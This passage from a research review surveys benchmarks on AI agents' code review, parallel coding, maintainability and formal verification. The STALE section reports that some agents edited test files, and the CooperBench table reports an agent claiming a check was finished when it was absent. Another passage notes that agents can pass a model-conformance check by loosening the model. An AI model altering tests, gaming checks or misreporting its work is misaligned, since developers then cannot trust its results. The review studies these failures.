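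Newer models also find more logic errors. GPT-6 Sol found 67.4% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol found 43.0%, with the same tools and effort setting. However, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be less than one.

Reviewing more thoroughly with Anthropic's Defending Code, a set of instructions and tools for security reviews, raised Opus 5.5's detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 tasks it completed. These reviews found six of the flaws that every model had missed, three of which depended on the timing of concurrent operations, as the DynamoDB outage did. But they cost about ten times as much. Each of the six reports that caught these flaws also listed 14 to 32 findings, and a developer would have to read them all to find the one that mattered.

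### Searching without a diff

If agents miss hidden bugs because the diff draws their attention to the changed lines, removing the diff might help. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to look for bugs in whole projects. They took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

Agents that searched a whole project in one session found less than 1% of these bugs. The researchers then divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and started a separate session for each. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol at a cost of $1,185, was 20.8%. Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, according to a panel of language models that the researchers checked by hand. Agents were simply finding different bugs from the ones maintainers fixed:

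| Kind of bug | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| No code for a kind of input the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Appears only in a particular environment | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Requires someone to look at the output | 0.7% | 3.8% |

This fits the pessimists' view that agents favour faults visible in a small piece of code, even without a diff. Giving each session only a few files may have encouraged that preference, though agents could open the rest of the project. None of the categories corresponds to interaction bugs. The closest is probably environment-dependent bugs, because a program and its environment can each work properly and still fail together.

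### Context and newer models

Early results suggest that giving agents more context may not help them find more hidden bugs. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, with three fixed prompts. The shortest contained the diff and a summary, and the others added information about related code and tests. All eight models scored lower with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

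Kumar also sorted problems by whether the evidence was in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file, or in files that depend on it. This is almost the comparison needed to settle the dispute, but the labels look unreliable. When given only the diff and summary, Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly as well on problems in dependent files, which it hadn't seen, as on problems in the changed lines. The paper also gives two conflicting counts of how common each type is.

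Agents that choose what to read may avoid some of the problems with long prompts. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reports that irrelevant context often distracts models, and recommends letting them explore the code and test their own hypotheses. It also warns that agents can focus so much on the wider context that they miss obvious errors nearby.

A review tool's design can also restrict what an agent reports. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a tool that gives each changed file to a separate agent. The agent can look up callers and read changes to other files, but its instructions forbid it to comment on problems in those files. This keeps reviews focused and cheap. But if two changed files conflict and each looks correct on its own, each agent could decide that the problem belongs to the other file, which would be one of Leveson's boundary errors.

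Companies that use or sell AI reviewers have published some results for newer models. DoorDash, the delivery company, tested combinations of a "scout" model and a reviewer on 105 cases. Its production system found 53.6% of the problems, weighted by severity, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5 without a scout. The two systems used different models, so the scout may not explain the difference. A combination with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the reviewer found the most. In CodeRabbit's own test, Fable 5 caught about as many bugs as the company's existing reviewer, but CodeRabbit did not make it the default because of its precision and the volume of its comments.

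CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) is the most encouraging result for optimists. Astra caught about 4% more bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but 20% more in difficult reviews that required reasoning across files. It caught 22% more than Opus 5 overall and 33% more in the difficult reviews. If these results hold up, newer models are improving fastest on the kind of bug that pessimists expect them to keep missing. However, CodeRabbit calls the results early. The gains are also relative, so going from catching 30% of bugs to catching 36% would count as a 20% gain, and Astra could still be missing most of the bugs in the difficult reviews.

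## Whether code written by separate agents fails when combined

CRBugBench and similar benchmarks measure how well agents find bugs in a finished change. But agents also write the changes, often with several working at once, and each may start before it can see what the others are doing. In the example from Xia and colleagues, a price cache and a bulk update written this way merged cleanly but left the service returning stale prices.

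Each agent's work was correct for the code it had. If such failures are common, companies that run many agents in parallel will create more interaction bugs, even if each agent does its own task well.

### Reviewed changes and constructed ones

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE around their check for tests that fail only in combination. If F₁ and F₂ are the tests that fail with each change alone, and F₁₂ the tests that fail with both, the number of such tests is:

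Δ = |F₁₂ \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|

Suppose the first change alone fails test a, the second fails none, and the combination fails tests a and b. Then Δ is 1, because only b is a new failure. The researchers say two changes interfere if Δ is above zero. They merge the same finished changes that they tested alone, so chance differences between two runs of an agent can't affect the result.

They got opposite results from two kinds of task:

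| | Reviewed Django changes | Constructed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Pairs of real pull requests that developers had merged | A scripted change to a real Django function, and a task that needs that function |
| Work done by agents | Both changes | Only the change that uses the function |
| Runs with interference | 1 of 834 (0.1%) | 105 of 108 (97%) |

From the reviewed changes, the researchers formed 4,262 pairs of pull requests that shared at least one edited file, and kept the 417 they could test from a shared starting point. Developers had probably already made these changes compatible, for example by settling one design before starting the next. The selection also removed pairs whose edits had text conflicts. These made up about 36% of one batch and may have included some of the most interdependent work.

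The constructed tasks leave an agent almost no way to succeed. The script renames a function, adds a required argument or changes its return type, and the agent has to call that function without knowing about the change. GPT-5.5 failed nearly all of these tasks but showed no interference in 72 runs on the most closely linked reviewed pairs, so the difference comes from the tasks, not the model.

Xia and colleagues say that the 97% doesn't estimate how often agents interfere in everyday work. A human who hadn't heard that a function was renamed would also call it by its old name. A call to a missing function causes an error as soon as anyone runs the merged code, whereas the stale price causes no error. None of the constructed tasks involves breaking an unwritten rule like the one the cache introduced.

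The researchers at first found much more interference among the reviewed changes, but most of it came from a grading error. They had tested each change alone against only its own task's tests, and the merged code against both tasks' tests. If change B by itself broke one of change A's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like an interaction, because they had never run that test on B alone. Some agents had also edited the test files. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran every test in every condition, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared, as had most of Garvin and Cohen's apparent interaction faults.

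Even a low rate could matter to a company with many agents, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of changes. Ten simultaneous changes form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. At one failure in 834 pairs, a hundred changes would produce about six failures. This is only an illustration, since pairs that share no file should interfere less often than those in STALE, and unreviewed changes may interfere more often.

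### Missing knowledge or poor reasoning

An agent can write code that is incompatible with another agent's change because it doesn't know about the change, or because it knows but fails to work out the consequences. Developers can fix the first problem by telling the agent about the change, but the second probably requires better models. To find out which problem caused a failure, developers can give the agent the missing information and see whether the failure goes away.

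In the constructed tasks, code written by separate agents usually failed when combined. Xia and colleagues found that giving the agent a short description of the other change fixed 89 of the 108 failed runs (82%). Some of the remaining failures were conflicts between edited lines. Among changes that merged cleanly, the description fixed 93%. In a simpler experiment with invented functions, a description of about 130 tokens (roughly 100 words) reduced the average number of new failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

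The agents had therefore mostly lacked knowledge. But these messages were accurate and complete because a template generated them from a finished change. Agents working at the same time can describe only plans and half-finished code.

### Two agents with separate requests

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested agents that really do work at the same time. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 cases. Each one combines a real programming task with a second task that another developer might plausibly have requested. The researchers wrote 27 of the cases by hand and had GPT-5.6 Sol generate the rest. The cases belong to two families:

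- In the 85 **contradictory** cases, both tasks change the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Each agent rewrites the same line for its own purpose, although a single line could do both.
- In the 70 **complementary** cases, the two pieces have to fit together. One agent might write a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary (a table of names and values).

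The name "contradictory" is slightly misleading, because one program can always satisfy both requests. These cases are unlike the conflict between call forwarding and Do Not Disturb, where somebody has to give up a requirement.

The researchers kept a contradictory case only if separate correct solutions failed when merged but a joint solution passed. In a complementary case, neither solution alone could pass the final test. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle a clash that is certain to arise, not how often clashes arise.

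Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the cases, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests:

| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
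| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's task | 56% | 83% |

With so few cases, differences of a few points mean little. But the drop from one agent to two unaware agents is large, and it also appeared when the researchers ran three open-weight models in two agent programs on all 155 cases. Their average success rate fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory cases and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

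Again, most of the loss seems to come from missing knowledge. When Opus agents could see each other's task, they regained 40 of the 46 points lost on contradictory cases and 26 of the 29 lost on complementary ones. The researchers also told these agents to solve both problems together, so this doesn't test the effect of knowledge alone. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew.

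Another comparison is relevant to the pessimists' premise that correct parts don't guarantee a correct whole. The researchers let agents see the tests for contradictory cases and debug their code until it passed. One agent with both tasks and both sets of tests succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 38% for two unaware agents that each had only their own tests. Better tests of the parts helped, but the combination still needed its own test.

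Some of these failures would be noticed when the code is merged. In 58% of the failed contradictory runs with parallel agents, each half passed its own tests but no combination passed, and 98% of those runs produced a merge conflict. Version-control software reports a merge conflict and stops until someone deals with it. The complementary cases are more worrying because in 53% of their failures, the two halves merged successfully but were inconsistent in a name, the inputs to a function or the form of the data.

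### Why messages helped so little

In contradictory cases, 88% of conversations between Opus 4.8 agents addressed the code in dispute, and 59% reached a definite agreement about names, inputs or who would edit what. But the agents read their messages too late. They mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work, so they left about a third of them unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

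Even a sound agreement didn't always lead to working code. Some pairs agreed on a joint design but used different variable names or quotation marks, so their edits still conflicted. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other, which is the kind of boundary error Leveson describes between human teams.

Pairs of agents that could see each other's task assigned the disputed code to one agent in 85% of their conversations on contradictory cases. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one.

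Having the agents work in turn avoids unread messages, since the second agent starts from the first one's finished code. This recovered most of the lost performance at about the same cost as working in parallel. But it would be impractical for hundreds of agents, because each would have to wait for all those before it to finish.

Agents also overwrote the previous agent's work in 30% of hand-offs when they could see the history of earlier edits as well as the current code, compared with 15% when they saw only the code. Mediratta and colleagues think that agents compared the labelled edits with their own task and mistook them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

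### Earlier agents as teammates

An earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), gives more weight to poor reasoning. It tested pairs of agents that knew they were teammates and could message each other throughout. The researchers wrote sets of features for 12 open-source libraries and checked that one program could include every feature in a set. Any two features from a set make a task, so a set of six provides 15 tasks, and the benchmark has 652 tasks in all.

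Each agent implements one feature in its own copy of the code. The researchers then merge the two changes and run the tests for both features. A small model resolves trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so they don't count as failures.

When agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each implemented one of two features, they succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate.

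Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what the code should do. Agents that named files and line numbers avoided collisions. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. In one failed task, though, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use. Their changes could merge cleanly and still be wrong, as with the price cache.

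The researchers also read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had said | 42% | Two agents told each other exactly what they would add and where, but one went on as if the other's code wouldn't exist. |
| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at certain lines and reported it finished, but the merged code didn't contain it. |
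| The agents failed to exchange information | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. |

Only the last of these is clearly a lack of knowledge. In the other 74%, an agent had heard its partner's plan or made a promise, and still wrote code that didn't fit. This is the best evidence in these experiments that information alone isn't enough. But it rests on the researchers' judgement of 50 runs by models that are about a year old. The Opus 4.8 agents in ParallACT exchanged fewer vague messages and often tried to keep their agreements, so at least part of the weakness seems to be going away.

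On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each additional agent brought another feature, some of that drop would occur even without interference, because there would be more to get right.

None of these benchmarks gave the same tasks to pairs of human developers. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members, but they didn't measure how often two people would fail at these tasks. The experiments therefore show that separate agents do worse than one agent that has all the information, but not that agents create more interaction bugs than humans who work equally separately.

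### Agents that build on agents' code

Most development is sequential, with each programmer adding to code others have finished. The later programmer can read all the earlier code, so lack of access to it can't explain a failure. Two experiments test whether agents find it harder to build on code that an agent wrote.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, present a method called CodeThread:

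1. Take a real programming task and delete the contents of the functions that it concerns.
2. Have an agent rewrite those functions, and keep its version only if it passes all the tests that the original passed.
3. Give the real task to the same model twice, once with the human code and once with the agent's.

Four models attempted tasks from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, the model solved fewer tasks when it started from agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes to several files. In three pairs the model solved more tasks, and in one it solved the same number. The largest gain was 6 points, which is one extra task out of 16.

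In 454 cases, the model succeeded with only one of the two versions, and 64% of the time it was the human one. Standard measures of the rewritten functions' length and complexity did not explain this gap. But the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes an empty value.

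This looks like how an interaction bug starts, because both versions pass every existing test but support different assumptions about what the code will do next. But a language model traced the failing test to such a difference in only about a fifth of the cases examined. Patel and colleagues haven't identified what caused most of the other failures.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents for longer. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences from 50 Python projects, each made up of three real changes. An agent attempts each later task twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own. Each attempt is a new session, so the agent has no information about its earlier work except what is in the code.

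Across five agent programs and two models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. When every earlier test also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Most of this loss came from old failures. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code was already failing earlier tests when the next task began, often because the agent had never solved the earlier task. No system solved more than 53% of the first tasks. Agents almost never repaired these failures, partly because they couldn't see the tests. A company that runs its old tests after every change would give its agents the results.

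When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents starting from that code completed 57% of later tasks without breaking anything, compared with 54% for agents starting from the developers' code. This seems to contradict CodeThread, where agent code led to worse results even when it passed its tests. Pan and colleagues used newer models, which may explain the difference, but the two experiments also chose their tasks differently. The results don't support the idea that agent-written code is always worse to build on.

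Code can pass its tests and still cause failures later, as happened in one of the SWE-Maintain projects. The task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped a function called `xrange`. The human developer defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the part of the file that the task used. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Then the project gained new code that used `xrange` elsewhere. The new code worked with the developer's version, but with the agent's version, eight of ten tests failed during a task unrelated to Python 3.

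Neither the agent's repair nor the new code was wrong by itself. The new code depended on an assumption that only the developer's version satisfied, much as the soup company's resend feature depended on registration being the only way to set an address. Comparing the agent's repair with the developer's is slightly unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the new code could see the developer's version.

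### Basecamp 5

Similar problems built up in Basecamp 5, a commercial product, according to Hansson. In early 2026, 37signals let its designers add features by prompting agents, without a programmer to write the code. Hansson says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this produced many pull requests that "individually perhaps could have been justified" for a moment but together "destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers had to clean it up by hand.

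In 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, a July 2026 episode of the company's podcast, a speaker says that a couple of times the company put code written by prompting an AI straight into the product and had to clean up afterwards. The company later adopted a rule that a senior programmer should look over any changes that designers or junior programmers make to the Ruby or JavaScript code. The reviewer may throw all of the code away and keep only the idea. The speaker doesn't say that each of the earlier changes had passed a careful review, so the episode is better evidence of problems caused by missing review than of the limits of review.

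Architectural damage is also different from an interaction bug. A program can become a mess and still meet every requirement, although the mess makes later bugs more likely. Hansson describes designers stuck in a loop where they asked for a feature, found that the agent had broken two other things, and asked for repairs that broke three more.

Hansson blames both missing knowledge and poor judgement. An agent builds what people ask for, while a human programmer might have offered 90% of a feature with a tenth of the complexity. That requires knowing how the rest of the system works and which parts of the request matter to the designer. An agent that can read the whole codebase could also propose a simpler design, but Hansson says agents tend to add new code instead. In On Rails' *DHH*, an interview from the week of the launch, he says an agent will write 1,200 lines where a change to the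 architecture could have reduced the job to 20.

He adds that people have long developed software this way, and that many codebases deteriorated after their original architects left. He worries about agents' speed because someone who can produce a lot of code quickly can also ruin a careful design quickly.

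## Whether AI can write the system-level specifications and proofs

Few companies check their software against stated properties, because experts have had to write the specifications and proofs by hand. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that specifying 50 entry-level programs can take two computer scientists about 220 hours, and that proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took about 20 person-years. If AI agents can do this work cheaply, formal checking becomes practical for far more software.

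Writing system-level specifications and proofs involves deciding which properties matter, describing the system in a form that a tool can check, and proving that the properties hold. Agents have become good at writing proofs and are getting good at describing existing code. The evidence that they can work out which properties matter is much weaker.

### Proving a stated property

The best results on proofs come from *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 849 tasks from eight systems written in the programming language Rust, including operating systems and storage software. Experts had already verified all eight with Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against its specification. Each function's specification has preconditions, which callers must meet, and postconditions, which the function then guarantees. Verus usually needs hints to prove that the code meets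 its specification. The researchers deleted these hints and had agents write new ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the tasks, while o4-mini, released seven months earlier, completed 17% with a similar agent. Opus did almost as well on a system that wasn't yet public, so memory of published proofs can't explain its high score. In one operating system project, models also finished 33 proofs that human experts had not.

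The experts had made the tasks easier, though, by breaking long proofs into lemmas, which are smaller statements that a prover can establish and then reuse. When the researchers removed the lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them, Opus's success rate fell from 92% to 87%. Each of these tasks cost an average of $52, compared with about $14 across the full benchmark. On the hardest system, Opus proved only 41% without lemmas, at $96 per task. Proofs about that system often require inductive invariants, which can be stronger than the property an engineer wants. For example, the statement that the last email went to an ordinary address was stronger than the soup company's rule.

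A bigger limitation for interaction bugs is that each task concerns one function, and Verus assumes that all the others meet their specifications. This is assume-guarantee reasoning in which human experts have already chosen the assumptions and made them fit together. The researchers say they have no evidence that models are good at dividing a project-wide goal into the right specifications for each function.

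### Specifications that have to fit together

Yan and colleagues introduced DafnyComp, a benchmark that tests part of that job. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) chained two to five unrelated functions from programming exercises, so that each one's output became the next one's input. They produced verified Dafny versions of these programs, deleted the preconditions and postconditions, and asked models to restore them.

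A specification can be true and still too weak for the next function in the chain. For example, the first function might sort a list and the second might return its largest item, which requires a non-empty list. If the model specifies only that the first function returns a sorted list, Dafny rejects the program, even if the code never returns an empty list, because the specification doesn't rule one out. Fragile specifications like this were the most common cause of failure, at 39%.

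Models verified more than 58% of programs on earlier benchmarks of single functions, but they did much worse on the chains of functions in *Local Success Does Not Compose*. In the paper's 2025 version, the best model succeeded on 7% of the chains within eight attempts. In the version published at ICLR 2026, the best result is 2%.

The comparison supports the pessimists less strongly than it seems to, because it exaggerates the effect of combining functions. DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, leaves the preconditions and postconditions in place and removes only the hints, so its tasks are easier for reasons besides covering one function at a time. The models tested were also old, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

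How a model works also makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 solved only about 3% of the chains within eight attempts. When the researchers used the same model to write the verified programs, it translated each program a piece at a time, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's error messages, and succeeded with 47% of them. The two tasks aren't identical, since the model could also choose how to write the Dafny code, but *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from error messages. GPT-5.5 produced verified solutions to 11.6% of 250 programming-contest problems in a single attempt, while the
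 paper's agent, which could revise its work up to 20 times, solved 56.4%.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives agents the verifier from the start. It contains 43 real projects converted to Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Each project has several modules and human-reviewed specifications, with 2,705 specifications across the benchmark. For example, one specification for a banking program requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The agent has 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it meets every specification.

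GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, partly because it worked more slowly. Every agent failed to complete the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs.

Completing a project is much harder than proving most of its specifications. If an agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each specification, its chance of proving all 63 in an average project would be 0.873⁶³, or about 1 in 5,000. GPT-5.5 did far better because its failures were concentrated in a few projects. The specifications it failed to prove in a project usually depended on the same few missing invariants, so more attempts at each one separately would not have helped.

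Ye and colleagues also found that specifications that refer to another module were hardly more likely to fail than those that don't. Failures were most common, at 47%, for specifications that require an output to account for all the relevant inputs. In a banking program, such a specification might require every accepted payment to appear in the ledger. An agent can't prove that by looking at a single function call. These results weaken the claim that agents struggle whenever code is spread across modules, but support the narrower claim that they struggle with properties of the whole system.

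In 80 of the 82 successful runs, the agent wrote lemmas that helped prove at least two specifications. Agents can therefore build the shared reasoning that a large system needs, though not yet reliably. Vero also leaves out most software whose parts run at the same time, so its results provide little evidence about bugs like the one that caused the DynamoDB outage.

### A proof checker for every part

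When several agents write parts of one proof, a proof checker ensures that the parts fit together, because it checks every use of a result as well as the result itself. Suppose one agent proves a lemma only for odd numbers, and another applies it to a number without showing that the number is odd. Both agents might consider their work finished, but the checker rejects the second agent's proof. In the experiments with two coding agents, by contrast, code that returned a list could merge cleanly with code that required a dictionary.

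This lets many agents work on one large piece of software at the same time. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using many Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. Each agent has its own copy of the project, where it edits specifications and proofs, runs the proof checker Rocq and resolves conflicts with the others' changes. The result has 1.6 million lines, most of which nobody needs to read. Readers don't have to trust most of the specifications either, because these are steps towards one top-level theorem about the kernel, and if a step is too weak to support the theorem, Rocq won't accept the proof.

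Ordinary business software has no top-level theorem. The soup company had never written down its rule about disposable addresses. Its requirements also change whenever it adds a feature, so old proofs can stop applying.

Ordinary tools also check much less. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, can reject code that passes a number to a function that requires text, but it treats an email address as text whether or not the address has passed the registration check. The soup company's engineers could have defined "checked address" as a separate data type and allowed validation emails to go only to addresses of that type. The compiler would then have rejected the code in the change feature that put an unchecked address on file for the resend feature to use. But the engineers would first have had to notice that resending depended on the check.

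### Modelling existing code

Model checking requires a model of the system, and experts have often spent months writing one. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) automates this work with coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.8. The tool reads a system's code and documents, writes a TLA+ model and a list of rules, and searches the model for violations. A complete run takes about 1.5 to 10 hours.

An agent can easily write a model that doesn't match the code, so the tool checks for mismatches in two ways. It first adds logging to the real program, runs it, and tests whether the model allows the recorded sequence of events. This exposes a model that is too strict, but an agent can pass the test by making the model too permissive. For example, if a group of computers elects a leader, a model that lets each computer vote for anybody will match every recorded election, even if the real program enforces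 strict voting rules.

The tool therefore also checks the model against rules the system is known to follow. This caught a mistake in a model of Kudu, a data store that keeps copies of a log on several machines. To make the model match a recording, the agent had let an incoming message always overwrite the end of a machine's log. The model checker found that a delayed message could erase an entry the machines had already agreed to keep. The real code overwrites entries only when they conflict with the message, so the agent had to correct the model.

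Recordings cover only what happened while the program ran. If the soup company's programmers had forgotten to expire old validation links after a change of address, the tool would detect that the model was wrong only if somebody clicked an old link during a recorded run.

When the search finds a violation, the agent tries to reproduce it in the real program. Across 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB, the researchers found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 by the time of the paper. Model checking exposed 200 of the 249, and agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code.

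The researchers don't count interaction bugs separately, but some of their examples come close. In one HashiCorp library, a group of servers has a leader that regularly signals that it is running. The other servers elect a new leader only if the signals stop. If the leader's disk stalls, the leader can no longer save data but keeps sending signals, so the group can't save anything or replace the leader. Both the signals and the election rule are sensible, but together they cause a failure when the disk stalls.

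These results are good evidence that agents can now build useful models of complicated systems. They don't show how many bugs the models missed, because nobody knows how many the 48 systems contain.

Simpler methods do much worse. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, asked older open-weight models to translate 400 short Python programs into TLA+. Within three tries, the best model produced a translation that ran without errors for 66% of the programs. Even with worked examples, the models' translations reproduced on average no more than half of the states in the correct versions. Specula used both a newer model and more checks, so it isn't clear which explains more of the difference.

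### Specifications in plain language

An agent could also describe each component in English instead of formal notation. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tried this on C programs with possible memory errors, such as using memory the program has already released. Their tool has a language model summarise what each function requires and does, starting with functions that call no others. One requirement might be that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) must not refer to released memory. The model then checks each calling function against these summaries instead of rereading all the code.

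The researchers compared this method with giving the same model the whole program at once, on about 2,500 test cases. These are the totals across their three groups of tests:

| Model | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, with summaries | Missed bugs, whole program | Missed bugs, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 267 | 307 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 106 | 277 | 218 | 97 |
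| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 490 | 364 | 65 | 113 |

Summaries helped Claude and Qwen find more bugs but also made them raise more false alarms. Gemini found fewer bugs with summaries and raised fewer false alarms. Nearly all of its reduction in false alarms came from short synthetic tests, and the researchers say that part of the comparison is still running.

The summaries helped most consistently on the group of tests that included code from real programs, where all three models missed fewer bugs. Qwen's missed bugs in that group fell from 44 to nine. This fits the optimists' view that models do better when given the right information about other components in compact form. But if a summary leaves out a condition, the mistake carries over to every function that relies on that summary, and there is no proof checker to catch it.

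A conventional verifier, CPAchecker, made no errors on a slightly larger set of tests, but it couldn't decide 247 cases. Claude answered every time, but it raised 354 false alarms and missed four bugs. An engineer could use Claude to look for likely bugs, but not to show that a program has none.

### Finding the properties that matter

The rule in this experiment was known in advance because it applies to every C program, none of which should use memory it has released. Rules specific to one system have to be found first. Specula looks for them in documents, tests, bug reports and the history of code changes, and the agent has to cite evidence for each one.

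A system's code history can reveal rules that differ from those in a textbook. MongoDB's method for copying data resembles Raft, a published protocol that requires a change to be stored safely on most machines before the system reports it as committed. MongoDB can be set to report the change while it is still only in memory, which is faster. The agent found this design decision in the code's history and wrote a weaker rule to match it.

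The same method might work for the soup company if someone had left a note explaining that the registration check was there to stop spammers from validating accounts. Without such a note, the agent would have to guess, and it might discard a correct guess. When Specula reproduces a violation that causes no visible harm, the agent must consider whether the rule was too strict. A spammer's account looks like any other valid account, so the agent could reasonably decide that the company never meant to forbid it.

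Agents often fail to recognise a wrong result even when they have a description of the right one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,066 faults in Python functions written by language models, excluding those that almost any test would reveal. AI-written test suites ran the faulty behaviour for about a third of these faults on average, but reported only 1% to 2% of them. When the tests ran the faulty behaviour without reporting it, they expected the wrong result or didn't check for the right one.

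The researchers then made the task easier by choosing inputs that triggered the faults, hiding the faulty code so that the model couldn't copy its behaviour, and asking the model to work out the correct result from the task description. Only the test suites selected for their ability to expose small planted errors improved, with detection rising by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Even in the best case, the suites caught only about 30% of the faults. The experiment used mostly small models, such as GPT-5 mini, so stronger ones may do better. But it tested single functions with written descriptions, while a system-level property often has no description and is spread across the code.

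Proofs have the same weakness, because an agent can prove only what somebody has stated. Breen and colleagues ran some of their verified contest solutions on the contests' original tests. Of 127 proved solutions to easy and medium problems, 89 failed, 83 because they ran out of time and six because they ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit time or memory, so agents could choose slow methods that were easy to prove correct. Translating the programs from Dafny to Python also slowed them down.

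Ye and colleagues saw agents make the same choice in a few Vero projects, replacing a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that still met every specification. If the rest of a system depends on a component's speed, the system can therefore fail even when the component's proof is correct.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports more serious examples from a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a language designed for verification. One program derived encryption keys with elements in the wrong order, yet passed every proof. Another worked for only one choice of settings. The project needed other checks to catch such defects, including comparison with known correct results, human review of the specifications, and trials in which the programs communicated with independently built software. A proof about one component can't replace those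 trials, because they test components in combination.

The soup company's site shows how complete a proof can be and still leave an interaction bug in place. Suppose an agent proves that the site meets these four requirements:

1. Registration rejects disposable addresses.
2. Users can change to any address, including a disposable one, before they validate their account.
3. The resend button sends a new validation email to the address on file.
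4. Clicking the link in the latest email validates the account.

The spammer's route breaks none of the requirements. The second, third and fourth together guarantee that the route works, so any site that meets them lets the spammer in, and a better prover would only make this more certain.

Adding the rule on disposable addresses would make a proof impossible, because the rule contradicts these requirements. In such cases, Vero lets an agent submit a proof that each specification in a group can be met separately but that no program can meet them all. Vero's creators use these proofs to find mistakes in the benchmark. The soup company would learn from such a proof, before anyone had written the site, that its requirements conflict.
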